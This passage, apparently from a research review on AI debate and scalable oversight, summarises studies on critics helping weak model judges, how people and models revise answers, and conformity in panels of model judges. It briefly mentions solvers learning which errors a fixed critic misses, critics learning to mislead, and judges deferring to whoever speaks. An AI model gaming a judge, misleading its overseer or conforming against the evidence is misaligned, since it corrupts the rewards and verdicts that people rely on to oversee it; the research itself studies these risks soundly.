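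Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in early experiments, where debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of ten solutions applies little optimization pressure, while thousands of training updates give a solver time to learn which errors a fixed critic misses. If so, training the critic matters most in long runs, which also give the critic the most time to learn to mislead.

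### When a critique helps the judge

The effect of rewarding models for persuasion depends on how judges respond to what they read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A strong model answered programming questions or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The judge could always see the question and the proposed answer.

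They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer itself or merely summarized the speeches:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
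| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still well beyond chance. In the three successful pairs, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because the solver learns to repeat wrong answers when the judge accepts them.

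Elasky and colleagues argue that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing right answers and the judge checks what the critic writes. In the two pairs where critique failed to help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once a critic was present and reported its disagreement as testimony. This looks like deference to whoever speaks, although it didn't measurably reduce their accuracy. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability. Further rounds of argument made no difference in any pair.

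### How people and models changed their minds

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded changes from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. They wrote pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. A person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other people instead questioned a single adviser that argued for either the true statement or the false one.

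With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| | Single adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 41 | 38 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right at the end | 39 | 53 |
| Resistance | 56% | 89% |
| Utility | 41% | 35% |

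With debate, people kept more of their right answers than with a single adviser. This difference in resistance is far too large to be chance, but the small difference in utility could easily be. People with a single adviser changed their minds in both directions about equally often, and their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% after a debate. The study has no group that simply answered twice, so people may have made some of these changes without any advice or debate.

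The model judges did not improve so consistently. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading the debates. The last column applies the human rates for debate, 89% resistance and 35% utility, to each model's starting accuracy:

| Judge | Before | After | Expected at human rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82% |
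| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 74% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct than people did. If a judge changed its answers at the same rates as people, debate would raise its accuracy only from a starting point below about 77%. Four of the six models did better than those rates predict, so much of the title's contrast between people and models comes from their different starting accuracies. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because many of the people's right answers must have been guesses, which are easier to give up. Gemma clearly failed, since its final accuracy was slightly below chance.

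Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models false beliefs through their prompts. Among judges told to hold the false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompt included instructions to answer from that perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that didn't change may have been following the first instruction.

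### When judges conform to each other

A developer might try to make the reward more reliable by using several judges. Carro and colleagues tested panels that read a debate and then discussed it, and found that conformity returned. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

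The majority was more likely to move minority judges away from the right answer than toward it. Minority judges given the true belief abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with judges abandoning a right answer 18.7% of the time and adopting one 25.8% of the time. The reversal was clear only in panels of seven, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone.

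Voting without discussion avoids this problem. When groups of three people voted this way, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate instead, the discussion itself did not improve accuracy. For panels of models, neither kind of voting produced a significant gain, so adding judges does not make up for lacking one that can check the arguments.

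### No test in ordinary discussion

The effect of judge rewards on conformity among peers is unknown. None of these studies put a trained debater in an ordinary group discussion, with no judge to persuade and no side to defend, to see which answers it kept, and no such test appears to have been published. Kenton and colleagues leave even the effect on sycophancy to future work.

These incentives would probably make debaters yield less to everyone. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters practiced defending whatever side they had. The critics in the later studies practiced objecting, and solvers who wrote rebuttals practiced defending their first answer. Unlike training that balances resisting and accepting persuasion, none of these setups rewarded a debater for changing its mind when its opponent was right. If the habits carried over, resistance would rise and utility would fall.

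Solvers in the shorter debates are harder to predict. They never replied to a critique, so they didn't practice yielding or holding out. But they learned to write solutions that could withstand a critique, which might make them check their work more carefully and so keep right answers for good reasons.

A researcher could test this by showing the same scripted peers, some right and some wrong, to three versions of a model: one from before training, one trained with a judge alone, and one trained with a judge and a critic. The prompt should not mention a judge or a contest, because a model might argue stubbornly only when it recognizes that it is in a contest. The researcher should also score each model's final answer rather than its expressions of agreement, because of how Wells and colleagues' critic learned to use such expressions.
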